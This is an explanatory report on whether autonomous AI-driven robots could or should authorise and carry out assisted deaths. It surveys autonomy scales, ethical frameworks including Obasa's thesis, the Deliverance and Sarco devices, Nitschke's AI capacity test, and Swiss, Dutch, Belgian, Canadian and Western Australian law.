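# Should an AI-powered robot ever be given autonomous power to assist in ending a human life?

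## What would be handed over to the machine?

Assisted dying means helping a person to die at that person's explicit request. It is legal in some countries, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, and a crime in many others. Where it is legal, clinicians assess the request, and then either the patient or a clinician performs the act that causes death. A few philosophers have asked whether a robot run by artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some of this work, and whether it could ever do so with no human deciding or acting at the critical moment. Tonkens, in *Ethics of robotic assisted dying*, named the idea robotic assisted dying, which is the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous robots to help willing, terminally ill patients die. It remains hypothetical, and the theologian Chris Jones writes in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone* that no jurisdiction permits autonomous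 AI systems to perform assisted dying.

### Who performs the last act

In assisted suicide, the patient performs the final act using means someone else supplied. In euthanasia, someone else performs it, usually a doctor or nurse. In this report, "euthanasia" refers to cases where the patient asked for it, unless stated otherwise. "Assisted dying" covers both assisted suicide and euthanasia.

Withdrawing treatment is different from assisted dying. When a clinician switches off a ventilator that a patient no longer wants, the clinician performs the last human act, but the illness causes the death. Wits University's *Assisted dying* (2026), an account of a talk by two researchers from the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics, says the Council defines assisted dying as an act that follows an explicit request and is intended to cause death. This definition excludes withdrawing or withholding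 treatment, as well as pain relief that may shorten life as a foreseeable side effect. The law can also treat these practices very differently. *Reconsidering dependence on life-sustaining treatment as a criterion for assisted suicide* (Albore, Sorace and colleagues, 2025) explains that under a 2017 Italian law, patients may refuse even life-sustaining treatment without giving a reason, whereas a person who wants assisted suicide has to meet set criteria.

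### An assisted death, stage by stage

Laws differ in detail, but most assisted deaths follow a similar course. The patient makes a request. One or more doctors check whether the patient is eligible under local law and has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express this particular choice. Many laws then impose a waiting period to see whether the wish lasts; others leave the interval to the doctor. Shortly before the death, a clinician asks again whether the patient wants to go ahead. The performing step, the physical act that causes the death, comes next. Someone watches over the patient, deals with any complication and confirms the death, and the doctor then reports it. In the Netherlands that report goes to the municipal pathologist, according to *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*, a study of whether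 AI could help with such paperwork.

A machine could enter at any of these points, and at each one it could do a little or a lot.

| Stage | A machine that advises | A machine that acts alone | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Records the request and points out gaps to the doctor | Accepts the request as valid and opens the case | Authorising |
| Eligibility and capacity | Estimates prognosis; flags signs of confusion or pressure | Rules that the patient qualifies | Authorising |
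| Waiting period | Reminds the clinician to ask again | Determines whether the wish has held steady | Authorising |
| Final confirmation | Puts the question and passes on the answer | Treats the answer as consent and proceeds | Authorising |
| Performing step | Checks the clinician's preparations | Carries out the act | Performing |
| Monitoring | Alerts staff to signs of distress | Watches with no clinician present | Performing |
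| Complications | Suggests a response | Chooses a response and carries it out | Performing, with fresh decisions |
| Report | Drafts the report for the doctor | Files the only account of its own conduct | Review afterwards |

The authorising step is the decision that others may now help this person to die. How much judgement it takes depends on the country. Some laws allow assisted dying only for adults whom doctors expect to die within six or twelve months, so somebody has to estimate a prognosis. Researchers have already built software that does this for particular diseases. *Artificial Intelligence in Brain Tumour Surgery* (Williams, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicted one-year survival better than traditional methods in patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. Other laws accept serious and lasting conditions that are not terminal. The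 assessor must then decide whether the suffering is beyond remedy, which is much harder to determine from a scan.

Germany has an unusual legal basis for assisted suicide. Its Federal Constitutional Court decriminalised assisted suicide services in 2020 (it did not rule on euthanasia), and *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide* explains that the court based the right on the individual's will alone, with no condition of age, illness or unbearable suffering. An assessor working on that basis has to establish only that the choice is truly the person's own. The assessment then depends entirely on a judgement about another person's mind, although it might look easier to automate because there is no prognosis to estimate and no suffering to measure.

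The "now" in the definition of authorising also matters. Wits University notes that some laws require the patient to have capacity until they receive the drug, while others let an earlier advance directive stand after the patient has lost capacity. Under the stricter laws, a clinician cannot sign an authorisation on Monday for a machine to use on Thursday, because the authorisation holds only while the patient remains capable and willing. Whoever or whatever performs the act must therefore be able to tell if the patient loses capacity or changes their mind, which makes authorising and performing harder to separate in practice.

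### Levels of machine autonomy

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a human decision at the time. Surgery has the best-known scale for it in medicine. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels, on the model of the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands, as a remotely operated arm does.
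- Level 1, robot assistance: the robot guides or steadies a movement while the human keeps continuous control.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the human starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot completes it while the surgeon monitors.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot generates strategies, a human selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out without close oversight.
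- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon does.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot needs no human.

Most surgical robots in use have low levels of autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots it found that the United States Food and Drug Administration had cleared from 2015 to 2023. It placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Even the most advanced relied on a surgeon to review and decide what the machine would do. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the highest level as unachieved.

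Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) apply the scale differently in *Surgery 4.0*. They put robots that mill bone to a surgeon's approved plan at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put one such robot at level 3. They also argue that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act on the patient for years with no clinician involved. The lower rating for bone milling seems closer to the 2017 definitions, since the surgeon makes the medical decision before the cutting starts. The point about defibrillators is harder to dismiss, because doctors already trust these machines to act alone when a life depends on it. But a defibrillator responds to a heart rhythm and doesn't have to find out what the patient wants.

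A high level of autonomy is not in itself a measure of danger, because risk depends on the procedure, as Lee and colleagues say of their own scale. A single number also fails to separate deciding on an assisted death from carrying it out. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises an international technical report on medical electrical equipment that divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. Authorising an assisted death mostly involves selecting, while performing it mostly involves executing. Both require monitoring because the patient may have second thoughts.

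Doctors and philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean a person's authority over decisions about their own life, which is different from the autonomy of a machine. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025), a study of robots that care for older and vulnerable people, discusses both. A capable care robot can help an older person go on living at home, as they prefer. But it can also undermine their authority over their own life if its human likeness deceives them about what is looking after them. Giving the machine more autonomy may therefore increase or reduce the patient's, depending on what the machine does with it.

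### Three cases

It helps to fix three imagined arrangements, which differ in who authorises the death and who or what performs it.

In case A, clinicians assess and authorise, and the patient then triggers a device. The patient performs the final act, so this is assisted suicide using a machine, at or near level 0. Prototypes such as the Sarco capsule have brought similar devices to public attention. The device in case A makes no judgement about the patient. If its software tested the patient's capacity and stayed locked until the patient passed, the machine would have taken over the authorising step, but it would still rank low on the surgical scale because it would move nothing by itself.

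In case B, a clinician assesses the patient, confirms the wish and authorises the death, and a robot then performs it without a further human command. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes a similar division of work in dentistry, where some implant robots reach the site and prepare the bone by themselves, following a plan made beforehand, while a clinician supervises continuously. If the clinician in case B stays in the room, able to stop the robot, the arrangement resembles level 2. If the clinician leaves, it is closer to level 3, and the robot has to deal alone with a patient who hesitates, falls asleep or says something ambiguous. A robot that has to decide whether "wait" means "stop" is making part of the authorisation decision that was supposed to stay with the clinician.

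In case C, the robot examines the request, judges eligibility and capacity, authorises the death, and carries it out. With no human involved, this is level 5 autonomy; a doctor's supervision would make it level 4. Yang and colleagues observed that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, is practising medicine as well as being a medical device. In case C, it would be practising one of the gravest parts of medicine. They suggested that the medical profession might have to license such robots the way it licenses surgeons.

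The terms "assisted suicide" and "euthanasia" fit these cases poorly because they assume that a person performs the last act. In *AI-Assisted Suicide*, Battisti (2025) uses the title phrase, shortened to AIAS, for a death in which an AI system delivers the lethal drug at the patient's request. Battisti concludes that AIAS fares better both on the standard arguments for preferring assisted suicide to euthanasia and on the arguments for the opposite preference. The word "suicide" treats the death as the patient's own act. That is debatable in case B, where a clinician's authorisation starts the robot, and the death could equally count as euthanasia carried out indirectly. In case C, the patient's request is the only human act left. By that reasoning, a death looks more like suicide as the machine does more. This odd result is a reason to describe each case by its authorising and performing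 steps and leave the label open.

### The assumption behind the question

All of this assumes that assisted dying is sometimes permissible. Tonkens states this assumption openly and bases his argument on it. If it is false, cases B and C both fail, because having a robot do what no doctor may do would not make it acceptable.

Many people oppose assisted dying, most directly because they believe that nobody should deliberately end a human life, whatever the person asks, and that causing death is incompatible with a doctor's role. Bertini, in *The Right to Die Autonomy at the Limits*, asks whether a patient's request can express true autonomy or whether autonomy is bound up with a person's relationships, and holds that a right to die conflicts with the right to life. Opponents also fear that people who are ill, poor or dependent may feel pressure to die simply because they believe others would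 be better off without them. Supporters reply that competent adults should be able to decide how much suffering or loss of control to endure, and that it is cruel to make people endure suffering that nothing can relieve. Jones, who accepts assisted dying but not full machine autonomy in it, adds that doctors already withdraw treatment knowing that death will follow, so the difference between an act and an omission cannot settle the matter. Evidence can help test some of these claims, though it cannot show whether personal autonomy outweighs the sanctity of life. Wits University reports that in several well-studied jurisdictions the people who use assisted dying tend to be educated and comparatively well off, which counts against the fear that it falls mainly on the poor, though the finding may not hold where care is scarce.

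### Death at request and killing in war

People have argued longer and more loudly about machines that kill in war, especially autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) list the usual arguments in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*. Critics warn of an arms race and of weapons in the hands of terrorists and repressive governments. Advocates answer that some wars are just, that robots keep soldiers out of the line of fire, and that a robot might follow the laws of war more faithfully than a human would.

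The consent of the person who dies is not part of any of these arguments, and it doesn't need to be, since the people a weapon kills have not asked to die and nearly all of them would stop it if they could. Killing them has to be justified on other grounds, such as self-defence or the laws of war. In assisted dying, the person's request is a large part of the justification, and on the German court's reasoning it is the whole justification. The worst mistake is also different. For a weapon, it is killing someone who was not a lawful target. A robot in case C could follow every eligibility rule and still kill a person who had changed their mind a minute earlier.

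## What did Obasa argue in 2023?

Adetayo Obasa (2023), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence in healthcare settings*, considers how healthcare could adopt AI while keeping patients' trust. The 78-page master's thesis in applied ethics, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, covers diagnosis, treatment, nursing, mental health and hospital management. Obasa applies the four principles of medical ethics to problems such as bias and data privacy, then uses three ethical theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics) to consider "morally competent" AI in the form of a robot. Obasa proposes governing AI in healthcare through an ethics of responsibility, an idea that began with the German sociologist Max Weber.

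The thesis abstract doesn't mention assisted dying, so the applications that follow are inferences from the frameworks, and Obasa may not agree with them. Obasa also published a short article that year with Andrea Palk, who supervised the thesis. The article doesn't discuss assisted dying either, but it proposes rules specific enough to test on the three cases.

### The four principles

The four principles are respect for personal autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Philosophers call this approach principlism. No principle automatically outranks the others, so clinicians have to weigh them in each case.

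Obasa and Palk (2023), in *Responsible application of artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that patients need an informative explanation before they can meaningfully consent to a procedure that uses AI, and that some may fear or mistrust the technology. Respect for personal autonomy means that a robot could act only on an informed, free and settled request. In cases B and C, the patient would have to consent both to the death and to the machine's part in it, and someone who wants to die may not want a machine involved. A hospital that offered only the robot would leave patients who fear or mistrust the technology with a poor choice.

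How beneficence and non-maleficence apply depends on whether one accepts assisted dying. For people who do, the relief of suffering is a benefit, and the harm to avoid is killing someone who didn't qualify or had changed their mind. Obasa and Palk observe that AI systems may make errors as part of learning, much as people do. A radiologist can recheck a scan that the software misread, but after a wrongly authorised death nobody can ask the patient what they wanted, so the system would get no correction to learn from.

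Justice covers fair access and fair treatment. Obasa and Palk give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen less accurately for people without European ancestry because the algorithms draw mostly on data from people who have it. A system trained to assess decision-making capacity on interviews from one country might likewise misread how people elsewhere express doubt or defer to their families. It could wrongly refuse some patients and wrongly approve others.

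Collecting more data would help with bias but put privacy at greater risk. Obasa and Palk cite a study in which an algorithm re-identified 85.6% of the adults in a set of physical activity data, even though the researchers had removed protected health information. Re-identification could also let a relative or an insurer learn that someone had once asked to die, which few people would want.

The principles can also conflict. A patient may ask clearly and repeatedly to die, but partly to spare their family the cost of care. A clinician can discuss this with the patient and look for other help before deciding. In case C, the designers would have to decide in advance how much weight the robot gives each principle, or train it on other people's decisions and hope it learned a defensible balance.

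Obasa's abstract particularly emphasizes trust. Patients depend on practitioners who know more than they do, and have to assume those practitioners will act in the patients' interests. In case C there is no practitioner to trust, so the patient would have to rely on manufacturers, hospital managers and regulators, most of whom they will never meet.

### What would make a robot morally competent?

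"Morally competent" could mean only that a robot's behaviour meets the standards people set for it, or it could mean that the robot recognises moral reasons and weighs them for itself. The three theories differ over how much of this matters.

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Utilitarianism is the best-known version. Anton van Niekerk explains in *The ethics of responsibility* (2020) that utilitarians count happiness and unhappiness, giving each person's equal weight. On this view, nothing is wrong in principle with case C. If the robot caused less suffering and fewer mistaken deaths than doctors do, a utilitarian would have a strong reason to use it. But utilitarians must also count effects on people other than the patient. Obasa and Palk warn that even a small AI failure could seriously damage public confidence in healthcare, and a mistaken killing would be a large failure.

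Deontologists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results. Van Niekerk explains that, for Immanuel Kant, people must act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. Kant condemned suicide, so a strict Kantian would reject all three cases. Other deontologists think that respect for persons includes respect for a competent adult's decision to die. They would still forbid a robot from approving deaths to free hospital beds, even if freeing the beds did a great deal of good. A programmer could build that prohibition into the robot, but a robot that obeyed it might not be acting morally, because Kant thought that an act has moral worth only when the person does it out of duty.

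Virtue ethicists focus on the character and judgement of whoever acts. Van Niekerk draws on Aristotle's distinction between *techne* (technical skill) and *phronesis* (practical wisdom). A mechanic who knows how to mend a gasket can apply the same skill to the next car. Practical wisdom involves working out what a general rule requires in a particular situation, and people learn it by deliberating, alone and with others. The performing step seems to require mostly technical skill, and the authorising step mostly practical wisdom. This favours case B over case C, as long as nothing unexpected happens. If the patient hesitates, whoever is performing the act also needs practical wisdom.

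Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues tested how people judge human and robot nurses who either follow orders to medicate a patient by force or respect the patient's autonomy. Participants preferred both kinds of nurse to respect the patient's autonomy, and they accepted forced medication less readily from a robot than from a human. The findings held whether or not the patient later died, and whether or not the supervision was fully automated. The results suggest that people would expect a robot to stop if the patient withdrew consent, even if a doctor had already authorised the death. However, approval in an experiment doesn't make an act right, and forced treatment is very different from a death that the patient has requested.

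### The ethics of responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber contrasted two ways of approaching a moral decision. People who follow an ethic of ultimate ends do what they believe is right and blame any bad results on the world, other people's stupidity or God's will. People who follow an ethic of responsibility allow for what Weber called the "average deficiencies of people" and answer for the foreseeable results of their actions.

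Weber was writing about politicians, but the contrast fits engineers well. Suppose a company builds the robot in case C out of compassion, and a hospital then uses it carelessly. The company might say its intentions were good and the hospital ignored the manual. Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, this is no excuse if the company could have foreseen the carelessness. The designers would have to expect tired staff, relatives who apply pressure, and patients who say yes because they don't want to be a burden.

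The philosopher Hans Jonas extended the idea to modern technology. According to van Niekerk, Jonas held that traditional morality dealt with people close to the person acting, in both space and time. Technology lets people affect distant strangers and generations not yet born. A doctor who helps a patient to die is in the same room as the patient, while a programmer who sets the threshold for "capable of deciding" may affect thousands of deaths years later and in other countries. Obasa and Palk also take up Jonas's view, and conclude that those who govern AI must consider future people as well as the living.

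In van Niekerk's own version, a person who accepts responsibility must be able to give clear and considered reasons for the decision, and must accept blame or even penalties if those reasons prove faulty. Because people often have to decide without certainty, he expects them to act responsibly, not to be infallible. He compares moral reasoning to a court, where the parties argue towards a verdict and can then appeal. In assisted dying, any appeal has to come before the step that ends the person's life, which is a good reason to let a second person challenge the authorisation, whether a doctor or a machine gave it.

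A robot might be able to state its reasons, but it is much harder to see how it could accept blame or what a penalty would mean to it. The ethics of responsibility still doesn't by itself rule out delegation, because the people who build, approve and use the robot could accept the blame in its place. Weber also warned that no ethical theory can establish when a good end justifies dangerous means. A society that followed the ethic would still have to decide whether using a robot this way was worth the risk.

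### Opaque systems and serious harm

Obasa and Palk conclude that "black box" systems should not be used for procedures with a high risk of harm. These systems are so complex that people can't establish how they reach an output. They include many deep learning systems, which find their own patterns in large amounts of data. Making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate, and Obasa and Palk accept that the right balance depends on the risk. When a system's decisions carry a high risk of harm, they argue, people should be able to understand fully how it makes them.

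Obasa and Palk also make an argument about responsibility, which they divide into two kinds. Retrospective responsibility means accounting for errors after they happen. Prospective responsibility is the duty of everyone involved to introduce AI ethically. When AI harms a patient, they argue, humans should have been involved meaningfully enough for others to identify who is accountable. They conclude that completely autonomous black-box systems don't belong in certain healthcare settings, because these are "not appropriate targets of our ascriptions of responsibility and accountability".

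Both arguments count against case C if the robot is a black box. A mistaken authorisation would kill someone, and no clinician would have taken part in the decision. This conclusion is a direct inference from general rules.

Case B is harder to settle. The clinician who authorised the death remains accountable for that decision, and a robot that only carries out a fixed sequence need not be opaque. But a robot working alone also has to recognise speech, distress and hesitation, and engineers usually build these abilities with deep learning, which is opaque. They could allow the opaque software to stop a procedure but never to start one. That would reduce the danger, though the software might still fail to notice that a patient had said no. The safeguard would depend much less on the software if a clinician stayed in the room and watched the patient.

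The rule against black boxes also applies to case A if opaque software decides whether to unlock the device, since an error could be fatal. The rule could even cover software that only advises a doctor, if the doctor has no other basis for the decision.

### Would an explainable system pass?

Taken literally, Obasa and Palk's two conclusions rule out only black boxes. Suppose the robot in case C used a short list of published rules and recorded how it applied each one. Investigators could then trace a mistaken death to a faulty rule and to the people who wrote or approved it, so the objection about opacity would not apply to that robot.

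However, Obasa and Palk's reason for the second conclusion may also apply to explainable robots. If a machine is disqualified because it can't bear responsibility, an explainable robot is disqualified too, since being able to read its code doesn't make it a fit target for blame. They also report an argument that doesn't depend on opacity. The law deals with the rights and obligations of human persons, so those rights should perhaps not depend solely on automated devices, especially when the consequences could be dire. They put this cautiously and say that autonomous systems may require new frameworks of responsibility and liability. The article therefore excludes an opaque case C and gives reasons to doubt an explainable one, without ruling it out for good.

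If writing and approving the rules counts as being "meaningfully involved", an explainable robot could meet the requirement with no clinician present, but not if a human must take part in the decision about the particular patient. The wider debate about responsibility gaps, which are machine-caused harms for which no human can fairly be held responsible, is largely about the same disagreement.

An explanation is also most useful before the death, because afterwards it can help investigators and future patients but not the person who died. It can protect that person only if someone reads it in time, understands it and is free to refuse. But if a human reads the explanation and approves the death, that human has authorised it, which makes the arrangement case B.

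Some would object that this demands too much explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they help, and doctors can't always explain their own judgements. An opaque system that was more accurate than doctors might save people whom an explainable one would wrongly approve. The objection is strong where results are easy to check, such as whether a tumour is malignant. It is weaker for decision-making capacity, because researchers can compare the software with experienced assessors but have no independent test of who was right.

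### Where Jones draws the line

Jones, also from Stellenbosch, applies similar ideas to assisted dying in an essay for the news site News24. Jones treats AI in assisted dying as a spectrum and accepts much of it, including software that predicts a patient's decline or helps to manage symptoms. Jones even accepts that a robot could, in theory, give the drug once others had decided how to proceed, but argues that full autonomy crosses a moral boundary. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, a dissertation from York University in Canada, takes a similar view of medicine in general and recommends AI that assists clinicians rather than replacing them.

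Jones relies partly on the fact that death is irreversible. That is a good reason for strict safeguards, but it applies equally when a doctor performs the act. Jones also argues, specifically against machines, that they can't bear moral or legal responsibility, and supports this with worries about lost empathy and the human meaning of dying. Jones also fears that health services might offer robotic assisted dying to disabled, older or poor people as a cheap substitute for proper care. A robot could increase that risk even in case B, if it made each assisted death cheaper while good care stayed expensive.

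Jones defines machine autonomy as independent, self-adapting decision-making in an environment that humans don't regulate. Few people would defend that kind of autonomy. A more careful proposal for case C, with published rules, regular audits and a regulator able to shut the system down, might fall outside the definition. It would still fail Jones's other condition, continuous human oversight. An audit every few months isn't continuous, nor is the supervision in case B if the clinician signs the authorisation and leaves the room.

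## Which machines have been used, and what does the law allow?

No machine is known to have both authorised an assisted death and carried it out. The two machines discussed here, Deliverance in the 1990s and the Sarco capsule in 2024, were invented by Philip Nitschke, an Australian who trained as a doctor and founded the assisted dying organisation Exit International. With both machines, other people assessed the patient, and the patient performed the final act. Nitschke has also announced software that would do the assessment, and recent headlines about AI and assisted dying are mostly about that software.

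### Deliverance

In 1995 Australia's Northern Territory became the first jurisdiction to legalise euthanasia. Its Rights of the Terminally Ill Act set strict conditions, and Nitschke built a computer-controlled machine for patients who met them. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Euthanasia machine, Australia, 1995-1996*, explains that Nitschke wanted the patient, not the doctor, to have ultimate control over it. Someone else had to set it up. The patient then answered a series of questions on a laptop, and answering yes started the machine.

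The museum knows of four people who used it. Bob Dent, a carpenter with terminal prostate cancer, was the first person to die under the Act, on 22 September 1996, according to Charles Darwin University's *Bob Dent*. He died at home in Darwin with his wife and Nitschke beside him.

Doctors assessed the patients. The Act required a second doctor and a psychiatrist to examine each patient, and it imposed waiting periods. Patients used Deliverance only after these steps, so it is an example of case A, in which clinicians authorise the death and the patient triggers a device.

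The laptop did slightly more than a switch would. It treated the patient's answers as consent and went ahead without waiting for a doctor, so in a narrow sense the machine handled the final confirmation. The program couldn't judge those answers, so it would have accepted a yes from a confused patient too. At Dent's death, the real safeguard was the presence of a doctor who knew him.

The Independent reported in 1996 that Nitschke had announced administering the lethal drug himself, by means of the machine, which didn't quite match its design. On the definitions used here, Dent's death was assisted suicide. The distinction mattered little in Northern Territory law, because the Act covered both a patient who took the drug and a doctor who gave it. The doctor could either provide the assistance personally or stay with the patient while it was given and until death. A doctor who stayed at the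 bedside while a robot acted, as in the supervised version of case B, might have satisfied that wording. No court ruled on this before the federal parliament overrode the Act in 1997 and stopped the territories from passing another until December 2022.

### Sarco and the death at Merishausen

Nitschke first built the Sarco capsule in 2019. By then he had come to believe that any adult of sound mind should be able to choose death without a doctor's permission, whether or not they were ill.

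proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) reported that Switzerland's "medical review board" had given Sarco legal approval in December 2021. This seems to be a misunderstanding. Exit International had a favourable opinion from a Swiss legal scholar, Daniel Hürlimann, whom it had asked for advice, and that isn't official approval. Swiss authorities later said that the capsule was incompatible with Swiss law, as Farrant (2026), in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide who can*, writes.

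Sarco's only reported use was on 23 September 2024, in woodland near Merishausen in the canton of Schaffhausen. A 64-year-old American woman with a serious illness affecting her immune system died in the capsule, which the Swiss organisation The Last Resort had provided. Thubron reports in *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI to decide who can end* that Nitschke said a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her beforehand. She then started the device herself. If that account is right, this was also case A, in which a human judges capacity and the patient starts the device. Van Kolfschooten confirms in *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond*, an essay written the following month, that the capsule ran without AI.

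Police arrested several people; The Last Resort said four. Swissinfo reported that within days prosecutors had released all but one and asked a court to keep that person in custody. He was Florian Willet, the organisation's co-president and, according to Thubron, the only one present at the death.

Willet spent 70 days in custody. According to Zrinski's *Bundesgericht* (2026), prosecutors initially suspected intentional homicide, on the theory that the capsule had failed and Willet had killed the woman himself. Bluewin's *Euthanasia Suspect released from custody in Schaffhausen after Sarco deployment* (2024) dates the report of his release to 2 December and quotes prosecutors as saying only that the suspicion was "no longer urgent", while Zrinski writes that they dropped it. The proceedings against several people for inciting and assisting suicide continued, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss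 authorities release right-to-die activist in Sarco ‘suicide capsule’ case*. Willet died by assisted suicide in Germany in May 2025.

If the capsule had worked, the woman had taken her own life, and the only possible offences were inciting or assisting a suicide. If it had failed and another person had completed the act, her death would have been a killing. Who performs the final act matters for more capable machines too. If a patient started a robot, something went wrong, and the robot chose a response and carried it out, it would be hard to maintain that the patient had performed the final act. Prosecutors would presumably turn to whoever had deployed the robot.

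The investigation has since extended to a journalist, a lawyer and a trainee. On 31 March 2026 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to search the devices of the journalist, who is Dutch and whom police had met on a forest path near the scene. The journalist had relied on the right to protect sources, but the court held that a formally accused person cannot use it to block a search. On 28 May the court decided two similar cases about the lawyer and the trainee, whose firm had advised The Last Resort. Swissinfo's *Sarco-Kapsel* (2026) reports that a cantonal court had refused access to their devices because it saw no sign that they had taken part in the death. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that decision, partly because the lawyer had been nearby and had reported the death to prosecutors. SRF's *Fall Sarco* explains that, in the court's view, this suggested a role beyond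 legal advice.

These rulings, the latest reported steps in the case, concern evidence, not anyone's guilt. Farrant reported that in January 2026 prosecutors had still not decided whether to bring charges and still had the original capsule. They have so far looked at almost everyone who was near the device, which was supposed to work without a doctor.

### The AI test

Exit International was already developing the AI test when proto.life wrote about Sarco in 2022, years before the 2026 headlines. esanum's *Suicide on demand* says Nitschke planned to base it on an existing test of suitability for assisted suicide. Cameron Stewart, a professor at the University of Sydney, had published that test in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2011. An online program would ask the person a series of questions, analyse the answers and issue an activation code if they passed.

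In early 2026 Nitschke described a version in which the person talks to an avatar, which then decides whether they have decision-making capacity. Passing this test would unlock the capsule for 24 hours, after which the person would have to take it again.

Reports differ on how far the work has got. Landymore, in *Inventor Building AI-Powered Suicide Chamber*, quotes Nitschke as saying that the AI "is now finished". Farrant reports that early versions are running but nobody independent has validated them, and that Nitschke hopes for now to use the test alongside psychiatric assessments. Both accounts could be true if "finished" only means that the software runs. Thubron's headline that the capsule "now uses AI" goes too far, because Nitschke told an interviewer that the AI part "wasn't working" when The Last Resort used Sarco, and there is no report of a later use.

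This is the variant of case A in which the capsule stays locked until the patient passes a software test. The test is an extra check if a psychiatrist also has to agree, but if passing it is enough to unlock the capsule, no human makes the authorising decision.

The 24-hour window is also a problem, because someone could pass the test in the evening and be delirious by the next afternoon, with the capsule still unlocked. Having to perform the final act protects people who change their minds, since they can choose not to do it, but it offers much less protection to people who have lost the capacity to decide. A clinician who speaks to the patient just before the death might notice that loss.

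Nitschke argues that the present system is worse than people think. He told Farrant that psychiatrists bring their own preconceptions, and that three of them can give "four different answers" about the same patient. He accepts that AI assessments can be biased too, and says he hasn't found a single psychiatrist who likes the idea. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, objected in 2021 that such systems learn from past data, may reinforce existing inequalities and make decisions in ways people can't inspect. Nitschke has not yet published independent validation that would help to settle whether any AI test of capacity could work, which is a separate question from whether such a test is legal.

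### Why Swiss law depends on the last act and the motive

Two articles of the Swiss Criminal Code set the limits. Article 114 punishes anyone who kills a person at that person's earnest request, even out of compassion. Article 115 punishes anyone who incites or assists a suicide, but only if they do it for selfish reasons.

The two rules date from the early twentieth century. Suicide was not a crime, so the drafters saw no reason to punish everyone who helped with one. They accepted that a friend might help out of loyalty or pity, but wanted to punish anyone who encouraged a death for personal gain. The helper's motive therefore determines whether the help is a crime, and who performs the final act determines whether the death is a suicide or a killing. Neither article requires a doctor, but other rules involve doctors, such as those on prescriptions and professional conduct.

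The authorities check these points after the death. 聯合新聞網's *安樂死非瑞士主流 安養中心看見臨終自主權*, a Taiwanese news report from a care home in the canton of Aargau, describes police coming to confirm that the resident acted voluntarily and personally performed the final act. In the Sarco case, the main issue is motive. SRF reports that the authorities suspect The Last Resort of helping for selfish reasons, which would be a crime even if the woman's decision was entirely her own.

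A patient-operated machine can therefore be lawful, at least under the Criminal Code. Case B, in which a robot performs the final act after a clinician has signed the authorisation, looks unlawful because the patient hasn't taken their own life. The clinician who started the robot risks prosecution under Article 114. Machines that patients start by voice are harder to classify. If the command begins a fixed sequence, the patient arguably controls the act. But if the robot then decides when to proceed or how to respond to hesitation, it takes over some of that control.

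A robot has no motives, so a court applying the motive test would have to examine those of the people who built, sold or ran it. A volunteer who sits with a dying person can fairly easily claim to act from compassion, but a company that earned money from every robotic death would find that harder.

In 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court considered the case of a woman who met the conditions for assisted suicide but was too paralysed to take the drug herself. A court in Florence had asked whether a doctor could give it to her. The Constitutional Court did not decide this, because the Florence court had not properly established whether there was a device she could operate. If there was, her death could still be an assisted suicide. A machine with very little autonomy may therefore be enough to give a paralysed patient access to a lawful death, and the law gives no reason to prefer a more autonomous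 one.

### Where a clinician has to assess or act

In most other countries that allow assisted dying, killing on request remains a crime, but the law exempts doctors, and in some places nurse practitioners, who follow set rules. *Conditional decriminalisation of euthanasia* (2025), an article on Belgian law, points out that relieving pain is a legal duty for doctors, while euthanasia follows "a different logic".

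| Statute | Who must assess the patient | Who may perform the final act | What the clinician must establish or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: Termination of Life on Request and Assisted Suicide Act | A doctor, after consulting an independent doctor who has seen the patient | The doctor, or the patient with the doctor's help | Be convinced that the request is voluntary and the suffering unbearable, and act with due medical care |
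| Belgium: Euthanasia Act of 2002 | A doctor, after consulting one independent doctor, or two if death is not expected soon | The doctor | Hold several conversations with the patient to be sure that the request lasts |
| Canada: Criminal Code, section 241.2 | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners | A doctor or nurse practitioner, or the patient | Offer a chance to withdraw and obtain express consent immediately before the death, with limited exceptions |
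| Western Australia: Voluntary Assisted Dying Act 2019 | Two doctors | A doctor or nurse practitioner, or the patient | Before administering, be satisfied at that moment that the patient has capacity, acts voluntarily and still wants to die |

Case C fails under all four, because each requires human clinicians to assess the patient. Software could advise them, but Dutch law requires the doctor who gives the independent opinion to see the patient, so an AI system couldn't replace that doctor.

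Case A fits more easily within laws that let patients perform the final act, provided clinicians have done the assessment and the device meets the other rules. The Belgian Act defines euthanasia as an act by someone other than the patient and doesn't mention assisted suicide, but the commission that reviews Belgian cases has accepted assisted suicide when a doctor is present.

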